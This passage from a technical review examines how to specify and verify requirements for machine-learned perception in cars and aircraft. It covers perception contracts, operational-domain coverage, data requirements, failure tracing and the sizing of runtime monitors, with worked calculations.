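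Since engineers can check conformance only on recorded data, they may have to revise a contract afterwards. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that refines a contract using both data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and it identified a low sun as a condition that could make the system unsafe.

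### Using a contract on the road

The permitted outputs depend on the car's true state, which is unknown while it is moving, so they cannot be looked up. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* therefore inverts the contract. For each perceived value, a second network predicts the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. If the perceived distance to the car ahead is 30 m but the true distance could be anywhere from 20 to 32 m, the controller brakes as if it were 20 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) similarly maps each perceived value to its possible error.

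The researchers tested the correction on a simulated car that follows another vehicle along a lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, giving 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios (73%) safe, and those journeys took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception.

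The proof of safety requires the true state to lie in the predicted set every time, but in tests on new data it did so in only 91.2% of cases. The paper attributes all 12 remaining failures to states falling outside the predicted set. Its results also depended strongly on the controller. In bad weather, the correction rescued all 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only six with the third, although all three used the same perception networks. This may be because each controller steers the car into different positions, and the predicted sets are less reliable in some of them.

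### What the controller needs from its network

Engineers can also start from the controller and work out the least that it needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm for this. M₁ is a model of the system without its learned perception, P is the safety property, and A is the weakest assumption if, for every possible perception component M₂:

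M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

The algorithm first checks that M₁ satisfies P with perfect perception, because otherwise no network could make the system safe. It then constructs A, which accepts exactly the sequences of outputs that keep the system safe.

In the opening example, suppose the car brakes fully when the network first reports a pedestrian and keeps braking until it stops. The weakest assumption is then that the network reports the pedestrian at least once in the first 68 frames. This requires far fewer detections than a recall of 95%, but it still rules out a network that finds 19 of 20 pedestrians in every frame and never reports the twentieth. A network that reports a pedestrian in every frame of every journey would also satisfy this assumption. The property P must therefore forbid unnecessary braking as well, or the algorithm will derive a requirement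 that allows the car to brake constantly.

Developers can use the assumption to monitor the network's outputs in operation, or extract specifications from it for training and testing. Like a contract, it separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones but does not limit how often unacceptable ones may occur, and no network will always satisfy it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) lists contracts as one of three approaches to verifying such systems. The second analyses the network together with a model of the sensor, and the third replaces the network with a probabilistic model. Only a probabilistic model of this kind could relate a contract violated in 8.8% of cases to a limit on accidents per hour.

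### How far can the measured figure be trusted?

Requirements that count only dangerous errors leave testers with fewer relevant examples. For the detector that found all 40 nearby pedestrians, a 95% interval for true recall still extends down to about 91% because the sample is so small.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, adjust a measured recall for sample size, for calibration (how well the network's confidence matches its results) and for coverage of the driving conditions. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* successes and *s* failures, these are:

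belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Their network found 470 of 480 German construction signs, a recall of 98%. The formulas turn this result into an opinion with a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The opinion corresponds to a probability distribution for the true recall, and they take the lower end of its 95% interval, which they give as 95.6%, as a cautious estimate. Recalculation puts that lower end at about 96.2% and shows that 95.6% is the lower end of a 99% interval.

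The paper accounts for calibration by multiplying belief and disbelief by the belief that the network is well calibrated and adding the remainder to the uncertainty. This lowers the cautious estimate to 94%. In another slip, the paper gives the uncertainty about calibration as 0.0002, although its formula, 2/482, gives 0.004. The two slips nearly cancel out, and a corrected calculation also gives about 94%.

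Coverage, here the share of the specified combinations of conditions that the data include, can make a much larger difference. Herd and Burton had no measured value for it, so they tried several. The cautious estimate is 91% with 99% coverage but only 70% with 90% coverage. At 90%, the method leaves as much uncertainty as a test on about 16 signs. The 70% is hard to interpret because coverage counts combinations without regard to how common they are. If the missing combinations made up a tenth of all encounters with signs and the network failed in every one, recall would still be 88%. It would fall below 70% only if they made up more than about 29% of encounters.

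The adjusted figures are therefore more useful for warning that evidence is thin than for deciding whether a component passes, and the researchers call for more work on how well the figures reflect the real statistical uncertainty. A single estimate made before release also cannot account for later changes on the road. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends the approach to systems in operation, and *CUBICS* (2026) addresses performance estimates for particular situations.

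### When the planner changes

Judging errors by their consequences requires a model of the controller and the surroundings, and if that model is wrong, the requirement can be wrong too. In the opening example, the permitted run of misses falls from 67 frames to 30 if a wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s², and to 25 on a dry road at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

A software update can have the same effect. A lane detector that is sometimes wrong by 1.2 m in the middle of the lane meets the contract for the half-correcting controller but violates the contract for the fully correcting one. If engineers replace the first controller with the second, the unchanged detector no longer meets its requirement. Cong and Luong found that the same change in perception can help one controller or planner and harm another.

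When a supplier sells one detector to several carmakers, the number of dangerous misses depends on each carmaker's planner, even though the detector's recall is the same. Under a contract, the supplier could show which set of errors the detector stays within and in what conditions, and each carmaker could prove that its controller is safe with those errors. After updating its planner, a carmaker would repeat the proof without asking for a new detector. It would still have to check that the supplier's data apply, because the new planner may bring the car closer to the lane's edge than the car that recorded the data.

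## Which conditions and data must the requirements cover?

A supplier can show that a detector meets a contract only in conditions that the supplier's data cover. Engineers take these conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), but an entry such as "daytime, in rain or light fog" is too vague to test. Developers need to know how heavy the rain may be, whether it can coincide with fog, and how many images to collect for each condition.

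### From six features to 1,728 combinations

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features of the surroundings that could affect its results. They expect domain experts to help set the limits.

| Feature | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 3 |
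| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 3 |

Their robustness requirement, MLR2, extends MLR1's limit, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, to all of these levels. The number of combinations is:

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Suppose testers also want to check the 95% detection rate from SR1 in every combination. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, they need 59 different signs without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For all the combinations, they need 101,952 signs. Some combinations cannot occur. If glare means low sun, for example, it does not happen in the dark. That leaves 1,296 combinations, which still require more than 76,000 signs.

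Paterson and colleagues require data for each "viable" combination of features, but their sample evidence covers each feature separately. From it they can identify a shortage of heavy rain, which they make up with synthetic images, but not a shortage of heavy rain in the dark. In principle, four images are enough to show every level of every feature once.

As a compromise, engineers could cover every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness. The table contains 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so the collection can be far smaller. But a dataset that covers every pair can still miss combinations of three, such as fog, a partly hidden sign and low light, which Paterson and colleagues name as especially hard.

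The levels also need units. To test the detector's tolerance of fog, Paterson and colleagues suggest adding artificial fog to the test images in steps. In their illustration, the detector no longer meets MLR1 above a fog level of 0.5, but an ODD would state visibility in metres. Suppose that a level of 0.5 means the fog removes half of the sign's contrast, and that visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A level of 0.5 then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m for a sign 80 m away, which is fairly light fog, and about 86 m for a sign 20 m away. At a visibility of 100 m, a sign 80 m away keeps only 9% of its contrast. An ODD that includes such fog would therefore need a much more tolerant detector, or a lower speed limit so that the car can recognise signs later.

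### Building up the ODD in parts

In the lane-centring case study, Shahbeigi and colleagues build up the ODD step by step from partial operational domains (PODs), which are subsets of the ODD that each describe a particular situation. Engineers first derive the performance requirements for one POD, such as a highway in sunshine. They then change one attribute, for example from sun to rain, and merge the new POD with the first. They continue until the merged PODs cover every part of the ODD that is relevant to the network. Each requirement ends up with a list of the PODs in which it applies.

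This prevents good results in common conditions from hiding bad ones in rare conditions. The airport-sign detector in the earlier example missed 42% of images in snow but only 10% on average. If snow is its own POD and the 10% limit applies there, the detector fails the requirement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues draw each POD as a tree of attributes and merge two PODs by merging their trees. The merged tree can overstate the coverage. Suppose engineers examine sunny days, rainy days and clear nights. The merged tree contains sun, rain, day and night, so a reader could take it to include rainy nights, which nobody has examined. The engineers therefore have to keep the list of PODs as well as the merged tree.

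They also have to decide which attributes to leave out, and record the decision. For example, Shahbeigi and colleagues say that road surface quality affects lane detection but air temperature may not. Yet a second paper with the same lead author lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera's image. Heat can affect how the camera records lane markings without changing the markings themselves. Road experts might exclude an attribute that camera experts would keep, so both groups need to review the list.

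The case study gives limits only for the first POD, so it does not show whether the required recall of 0.910 should be the same in rain, or how much data would be enough to check it.

### A grid of camera faults

The second paper deals with dirty, worn and damaged cameras. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, adapt situation coverage, a method that divides the situations a system may meet into the cells of a grid. Testers have used such grids to choose tests for whole systems. Here, the cells become conditions in the requirements, in three stages:

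1. Engineers start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade camera images. They keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels, give each factor two or three states, and note which factors depend on each other. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.
2. They combine the states within each of five groups of factors and remove combinations that cannot occur.
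3. They combine the resulting grids with the other operating conditions. Each row becomes a POD for which the detector has a requirement.

In the table below, the "all combinations" column multiplies the published numbers of states.

| Group | Example | All combinations | Published grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 | 36 |
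| Use | Scratched lens | 144 | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 | 12 |
| Effects of other systems | Unstable power supply | 24 | 24 |

The paper describes all five grids as pruned, but only one is smaller than the full set of combinations. Even that grid does not clearly follow the paper's own dependencies. One of them is that scratches occur together with obstructions on the lens, yet the grid's third row contains a scratch without an obstruction. Strictly applying all the dependencies within this group would leave 70 rows instead of 108.

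The five grids have 252 rows in total, which a team could manage. But separate grids do not cover combinations of factors from different groups, such as a scratched lens in low light. Combining all five grids would give about 80 million rows, even without rain or fog. Shahbeigi and colleagues plan to look for ways to select the most critical rows. Their position paper reports no experiment and uses expert judgements only to illustrate the process.

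In the first stage, engineers also discard factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because these don't change the content of each image. This is a mistake for a system that combines several images. The airport-sign component needs six detections in twelve images. If a fault halves the frame rate, the component receives only six images in the same 1.2 seconds and must recognise the sign in all of them. The component therefore needs a requirement that covers such faults, even if the model doesn't.

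The format of the finished requirements is useful whatever the size of the grids. Shahbeigi and colleagues take a requirement from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020) and add the conditions in which it applies. The resulting requirement is that when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position, under all conditions in a stated POD. A tester can look up that POD and see, for example, that it covers a clean camera but not a scratched one.

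### Conditions that people do not notice

All of these lists contain conditions that people can name. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid object that a network receives arrays of numbers and may divide up the world quite differently from people. They cite a widely used detector that mistook a mural on a building for a bus. They argue that relying too much on an ODD written from a human point of view creates false confidence, and that adding more conditions or training data closes only a few more gaps.

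Some evidence for this comes from *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), which tested a network that marks railway tracks in images. The network's average IoU (the overlap between predicted and true areas) across all object classes fell from about 58% to 44% when artificial fog was added, and to below 5% when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added instead. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise makes a picture grainy, but people can still see the tracks easily. Railway staff writing an ODD would probably mention fog but not graininess.

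Ryan and McDermid also cite the Tempe crash, but it supports their argument less well. Uber's operators knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, so the missing condition was one that people understood but had left out.

Ryan and McDermid propose "interrogating" the trained network to find the conditions in which it works, instead of refining the operational design domain (ODD) further. Engineers would compare these conditions with the original ODD and look for gaps. They would retrain the network only if a gap was dangerous and the rest of the system could not compensate for it. Otherwise, they would monitor for the conditions in which the network fails. Ryan and McDermid say they do not know how feasible this is. One difficulty is that somebody has to translate the findings into conditions that a safety engineer can recognise, such as "at dusk with wet leaves on the track".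 Another is that retraining can change the gaps, so the team may have to repeat the work for each version.

### Aviation's categories of data

Aviation engineers have proposed describing the ODD through the data a network will receive. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, developed the approach for the planned ED-324 standard. Engineers list parameters of three kinds, with their ranges and, where relevant, how often each value occurs:

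- environmental parameters, such as air temperature
- operational parameters, such as altitude
- system health, such as whether a sensor has failed

The system, the ML component and the model each have their own domain. In the paper's example, a component works during take-off at airspeeds up to Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound) and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model covers only altitudes from zero upwards because there is too little data from below sea level. The component therefore needs a requirement to keep inputs from below sea level away from the model. Another part of the system has to handle those take-offs.

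Each input then belongs to a category. "Nominal" inputs lie inside the domain and cause no special concern. The table shows examples of the other categories for the model.

| Airspeed and altitude | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1, 0 ft | Edge case | One parameter is at its limit |
| Mach 0.4, −1,300 ft | Outlier | The altitude is outside the model's range |
| Mach 0, 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Both parameters are at their limits, but no runway is that high |
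| Mach 0.35, 2,000 ft | Inlier | The true altitude is 20,000 ft, and a scaling error has moved it into range |
| Mach 0.3, 14,000 ft | Novelty | Both values are in range, but an unlisted parameter, the air temperature, differs from the training data |

A simple range check finds the outlier but not the inlier. To find the inlier, the component can compare the altitude with a second, independent source. Novelty is the hardest category to detect in operation. The input counts as a novelty because engineers did not know that temperature mattered and so left it out of the parameters. The component may still detect the novelty if the model's output falls outside the permitted range.

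Kaakai and colleagues' novelty example is exaggerated. In it, the model responds to Mach 0.3 as it should respond to Mach 0.225, and they attribute the difference to warmer air. The Mach number at a given airspeed falls as the air warms, because sound travels faster. But the air at 14,000 feet would have to be at about 190°C to lower it from 0.3 to 0.225. A more realistic increase of 30°C lowers it only to about 0.28. The principle still holds, and a model that controls an aircraft close to its limits might be sensitive to the smaller difference.

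The categories help engineers assign responsibility, but people still choose the parameters, so Ryan and McDermid's objection remains. Outliers call for a monitor, inliers for better checks on data processing, and novelties for a review of the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover some of these inputs only in testing or in service, and then to add parameters or change their ranges. Their example is a cargo aircraft that leaves the specified domain because heavy aircraft can reach Mach 0.5 during take-off.

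### Does robustness need its own requirement?

Under AMLAS, engineers write separate performance and robustness requirements. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue in both of their papers that the two should be combined by writing performance requirements and specifying the PODs in which each one applies.

For the stop-sign detector, it makes little difference whether engineers write one requirement or two. MLR2 is already MLR1 plus a list of conditions, so it could equally well be one requirement with several PODs. Whether the limit applies to the average or to each condition matters more, as the airport-sign detector's results in snow show, and engineers can make the wrong choice with either one requirement or two.

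A separate requirement is useful when it measures something else. For example, a recall limit for each POD would not replace the human-vision benchmark's rule that the model keep its original answer when an image changes. Kaakai and colleagues mention another use of robustness, which is to design the model for a larger domain than the system needs. A model designed for speeds up to Mach 0.45 would then have a margin if the aircraft exceeded Mach 0.4.

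Pai, one of Kaakai's co-authors, would divide a single error budget between abnormal and ordinary images. The safety assessment needs a single budget because an aircraft that misses a sign is in the same danger whatever the cause. If engineers gave performance and robustness separate limits of 12.4% each, the total could be twice what the fault tree allows. Engineers can write the two requirements separately, but they have to count the errors from both against the same budget.

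### Four properties of the data

Once the conditions are clear, engineers can specify the data. AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties. Relevance is how well the data represent the vehicle's own sensors and surroundings. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data. Balance is the number of samples in each class, and completeness is whether the data include all the conditions in the robustness requirements.

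Paterson and colleagues give at least one example of each for road signs, and some are hard to test or easy to satisfy in the wrong way:

- For relevance, the images have to be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's camera. As evidence, they suggest that the two cameras have comparable characteristics and the same resolution. But a lens with half the field of view makes a distant sign about twice as large in the image, even at the same resolution.
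- For accuracy, each box has to contain the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it. A box around the whole image also satisfies this. It needs an upper limit, such as the 10% that AMLAS allows for pedestrians.
- For balance, there has to be an equal number of samples for every sign in the British Highway Code. The sample evidence achieves this by merging rare wildlife warnings into one class and leaving out some of the many speed-limit signs. Equal numbers make a wildlife warning as important as a stop sign, although missing a stop sign is usually more dangerous.

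Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement for pedestrians at crossings shows how to derive more specific requirements. The first step is to define "near". A car at 30 mph takes 3.7 seconds to cover the 50 m to the crossing, and a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 5.6 m in that time. Labellers therefore have to mark everyone within about 6 m of the crossing. If they marked only people at the kerb, the network would learn not to detect someone 4 m away who could be in the road when the car arrives.

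For the next step, suppose the camera is 1.4 m above a flat road and its image is 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. Suppose also that the detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, as in SMIRK. The requirements below are illustrative and do not come from either paper.

| Property | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An adult 1.7 m tall and 50 m away shall be 51 to 62 pixels tall in the image | Calculate the height from the camera's specifications and measure a sample |
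| Accuracy | Labellers shall mark the lowest point of everyone within 6 m of the crossing, with an error of at most 2 pixels | A second person labels a random sample |
| Balance | The test data shall include at least 42 different people in each of four groups: adults on foot, children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles | Count people, not images |
| Completeness | The test data shall include at least 42 different people in each combination of light (day, dusk, night), weather (dry, rain, fog, snow) and visibility (whole body, half hidden) | Count people in each of the 24 combinations |

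With this camera, the adult is about 57 pixels tall, and the first requirement allows this height to vary by 10% either way. With a 30-degree field of view, the same person would be 122 pixels tall, so the images would fail the check even though a reviewer might think they look very similar.

The 2-pixel limit follows from the "correct position" in the original requirement. At 50 m, moving the mark at a person's feet by one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.1 m. A 50 cm limit, like SMIRK's, would require labels accurate to half a pixel. Labellers cannot reliably be that accurate by eye, so the developers would have to measure the distance with another sensor, such as a laser scanner.

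The figure of 42 people comes from the miss limit. If the detector finds all 42, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 7% of that group in the tested conditions. If it misses one, they need 66 people in total for the same confidence. Completeness requires 24 × 42 = 1,008 people, and covering all four groups would require 4,032.

These figures apply only to the test data. No comparable formula gives how many wheelchair users the training data must include, so developers have to find that out by experiment. Under AMLAS, the development data should be balanced and complete, but the people who verify the finished model can concentrate on difficult cases. Such a test is good at finding faults, but its overall miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary driving unless testers weight each condition by how often it occurs.

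The four groups of people are also only a guess at which differences matter. The search of domain knowledge that Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues proposed can suggest further groups and gives engineers something to compare the dataset with. But the attributes that people mention often are not necessarily the ones that the network handles poorly. A list of such attributes is a good source of completeness requirements, but engineers still need to look for more.

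### What engineers find hard to specify

Companies rarely have precise data requirements. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) identifies 17 difficulties, in six groups, from interviews with ten people, including two academics with industrial experience. The five companies involved worked on cars, telecommunications, industrial cameras and connected devices. Several interviewees said that companies select data out of habit, following undocumented practices.

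Six of the ten described a lack of requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One had been told to collect data in varying weather and asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A requirement that images contain a road was similarly unclear because it did not specify what the road should be like.

There may also be no test for completeness before development begins. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, analysed the same seven group interviews from the Swedish car industry that provided the evidence on breaking down requirements. One participant described the operational design domain (ODD) as the result of a loop, in which engineers find conditions that the function cannot handle and exclude them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Excluding conditions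 is reasonable, but it creates new requirements. If the engineers exclude thick fog, the car has to detect when fog forms on the road ahead and respond safely.

Inconsistent labels caused more trouble than imprecise ones. One participant worried less about boxes that were two pixels out than about hundreds of labellers putting the same type of object into different classes. At a later workshop, participants cast 31 votes on annotation problems. Consistency received five, the most of any problem, and pixel precision received none, but the ranking is uncertain with so few votes. The calculation for the crossing also shows that a two-pixel error can matter a great deal for distant pedestrians.

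Participants also described a trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels, since a fixed budget covers either many images with rough labels or fewer with precise ones. For the crossing, a sensible compromise would be to require precise positions in the test data, where errors distort the measured result, and accept rougher ones in part of the training data. No participant reported testing this compromise.

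The ten individual interviews also covered runtime monitors, which check a model's inputs or outputs while the system runs. Participants did not know which confidence score would show that a result was correct. They also had to run the monitor on a car's limited computing power and could not always see inside the model, sometimes because the supplier kept the details secret. One pointed out that a second check lowers the rate of correct detections, as SMIRK's safety cage does. Another wanted the monitor and model to share responsibility for safety instead of leaving it to the monitor alone.

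These answers suggest what a monitor's requirement should contain. For the excluded fog, it might read: "The monitor shall report visibility below 350 m within two seconds, in at least 99% of cases, and shall give no more than one false report in 100 hours." Engineers would have to derive each number from the car's speed and braking, and also set limits on memory and processing time. A requirement that the monitor "detect low confidence" specifies none of these numbers or limits.

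Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence scores to measured performance, selecting data more systematically and avoiding contracts that hide the model's workings. They did not test these recommendations. The evidence on monitors is also weaker than one would expect from the number of interviews, because one engineer supplied five of the eight quotations in that part of the results.

### Using data-quality metrics to find weak conditions

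Engineers can also begin with an existing dataset and look for what it lacks. Sahu and Carlan adapt defect-based testing from ordinary software, where a good test is one that is likely to reveal a fault. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a metric of data quality and the kind of fault it can reveal.
2. Measure the dataset and, if it falls short of the target, add data.
3. Test the model on the new data. A worse result means that the data have exposed a weakness.
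4. Repeat the process with another metric.

One of their metrics counts how many pairs of labels occur together in the images, like the 183 pairs for the stop-sign detector. The railway dataset contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%, but its only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. Fog, which would be a novelty in the aviation categories, was missing, although the network performed much worse in artificial fog. The metric did not reveal this gap because it counts only combinations of labels that somebody has already chosen.

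Counting pairs also does not show how many images there are of each. One picture of a child at night covers that pair, so the requirements for the crossing specify a number of people. Sahu and Carlan recognise this and suggest checking the proportions separately.

In the third step, engineers also have to check that the new images could occur within the ODD. A completely black image would lower the score more than fog does, but it would reveal nothing about driving. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that suggestions such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow need to be filtered by how likely they are in reality. Their experiments use only artificial changes, and they leave open whether synthetic images can replace real ones. The size of each drop in the score is therefore uncertain, even if the direction is plausible.

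In their other case study, a network detects stop signs in a German collection of traffic-sign images. It missed 3.3% of the stop signs in the original test images and 32.6% after the researchers added artificial snow. When they used a monitor to reject images that produced unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network, the network missed 7.9% of the stop signs in the remaining snowy images.

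The monitor lowers the miss rate from 32.6% to 7.9% by rejecting images, not by finding the missed signs. The network still recognises at most 67.4% of the snowy signs, so the monitor must have rejected at least 27% of the images, though the paper does not report how many. The monitor makes the car safer if the car slows down whenever an image is rejected, but not if the car ignores rejected images and drives past the stop signs in them as before.

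The result also shows a gap in the stop-sign example from York. Its six features include rain and fog but not snow, although it snows on British roads too. Adding snow with four levels would raise the number of combinations from 1,728 to 6,912.

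## How are missing or outdated requirements found?

Someone used to driving in Britain in January could have pointed out that snow was missing from the stop-sign detector's conditions. Other gaps become apparent only once a system is on the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its own buses. By early December, the district had videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 20 times since August, FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports.

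Waymo told the district on 17 November that software updates had fixed the problem, but Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports another citation on 1 December. Waymo recalled the software that month. According to Education Week (2026), the district had documented 23 incidents by late January and said they had continued after the recall.

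Waymo said that a software issue had contributed to the incidents (Michigan Public, 2025). The issue could have been a missing requirement, a wrong assumption about how school buses behave, or a network that misread the flashing lights, and each needs a different repair.

### Why requirements fall behind

A hazard analysis before release covers only the situations that somebody thinks of, and those situations can change afterwards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a car with a network trained on daytime images drives at night. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. If a city began to treat people on electric scooters as pedestrians, for example,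 many labels would become wrong even though the images looked the same.

A covariate shift can make the evidence for a requirement out of date while the requirement itself stays valid. For example, if snow became twice as common, the airport-sign detector would miss 13.8% of images instead of 10%, with no change to the network. A concept shift is worse because it makes the requirement itself wrong, and testing against the old labels will not reveal the error.

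Retraining, which changes the model even if the environment stays the same, is a third cause of gaps. It adds to the requirements debt that Saeeda and Abraham describe.

### Requirement, assumption or model?

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL for tracing a failure to its cause. It starts from an older formula in requirements engineering:

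D, S ⊨ R

A system built to specification S should satisfy the requirement R if the assumptions D about the world hold. For a learned system, S includes the training data, the network, its confidence thresholds and the control code. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian, it violates R, so at least one of D, S and R needs revising.

Engineers first check whether the scenario is admissible. A collision with a physically impossible pedestrian, for example, is a "spurious" failure and does not count against the system. If the scenario is admissible, they look for the "obstacle", a condition that prevents the goal from being met, such as a pedestrian who appears too small in the image. The table applies this to the paper's example, an automated braking system. The 40% in the last row is an illustration.

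| Simulated failure | Diagnosis | What engineers revise |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits a child in clear weather | The network or its training data are inadequate | S: the data, the network, a threshold or the braking code |
| The car hits someone in extreme fog | The assumption that pedestrians are visible is false | D: the ODD gets a visibility limit |
| The network is 40% confident that it sees a person, and the car does not brake | "Always detect pedestrians" leaves open what the car should do when unsure | R: partial braking at stated levels of confidence |

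The diagnosis depends partly on which operating conditions the developer chooses to include. Bennaceur and colleagues treat a child missed in 50% fog as a genuine failure because such fog is plausible in use. A company could instead exclude such fog from the ODD, and the miss would no longer count as a failure even though the car had not changed.

### The braking experiment

The system combines conventional braking code with a pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5s network trained on a general collection of images. A search program combined pedestrians, surroundings and behaviours into scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA, favouring those that ended in a collision, late braking or unnecessary braking. The researchers then varied one factor at a time. They ran the baseline 25 times, each variation of distance, direction and clothing 15 times, and each type of pedestrian in fog five times. The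 car consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. It detected adults more reliably, with some failures at short distance, in bright clothing and in fog.

They tried four technical repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger network | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distance |
| Retraining on 1,000 labelled children | In scenarios that had failed before, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
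| Retraining with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

A fifth repair revised the requirements and the ODD, adding visibility limits, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and graded braking guarantees. Its effect was not measured separately.

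The results Bennaceur and colleagues report do not support their conclusion that the system needed coordinated changes at several levels. The 8% comes from the braking rule alone, and retraining alone eliminated the collisions in the scenarios where they report its effect. The samples are also small. With two collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 23% at 95% confidence. If the fog test after retraining again had five runs, five successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the same confidence level.

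The paper also attributes the larger network's late braking to its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. This diagnosis looks doubtful too, because a car at 54 km/h travels only 2.4 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, which can hardly affect whether it hits somebody. A team that accepted this explanation would set a strict limit on processing time and leave the real cause unaddressed.

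The original network had not been trained for CARLA, a simulator whose children are computer graphics, and the 1,000 extra examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator. The experiment may therefore have found and repaired a weakness with simulated children, which is little evidence about how the network handles real ones. Engineers could check this by testing both versions of the network on photographs of real children.

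Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that no stakeholders took part, that they grouped the failures mostly by hand and that they did not compare REAL with another process. Their example does show how to keep a record that links each failure to a named obstacle and each obstacle to a revised document or component.

### Making an assumption checkable

If engineers revise D to exclude thick fog, they assume that the car will never drive in it. A runtime monitor can check this assumption, but the monitor needs requirements too. Hodge and colleagues want these to be measurable, for example a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. For a moving car, the requirements must also set a time limit and specify what action to take.

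The following example uses invented figures. A driverless car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 43.3 m to stop. In clear air it recognises pedestrians 80 m away. As fog thickens, this range shrinks by 5 m every second, and the car leaves its ODD when the range falls below 60 m.

**Detection time.** The range falls at 5 m/s, so it drops from 60 m to the stopping distance of 43.3 m in (60 − 43.3) / 5 = 3.3 seconds. The monitor therefore has about 3 seconds to detect the change before the car can no longer stop for a pedestrian it has only just recognised. If the car then slows at 2 m/s², its stopping distance shrinks by about 7 m in the first second, while the fog shortens the range by 5 m.

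**Missed alarms.** Suppose the safety assessment allows one collision in 10 million hours because of unnoticed fog. The car meets such fog once in 100 hours, and in one of 1,000 of these encounters it would hit someone if it did not slow down. Then:

0.01 × 0.001 × missed-alarm rate ≤ 0.0000001, so the rate must be at most 1%

Showing this with 95% confidence requires 299 fog banks without a miss. Encountering that many would take about 30,000 hours of ordinary driving, so testers would need recordings or a fog chamber.

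A false alarm can make the car slow for no visible reason, and it may then be hit from behind. If one in 100,000 false alarms causes such a collision and the assessment again allows one collision in 10 million hours, the monitor may give at most one false alarm per 100 hours.

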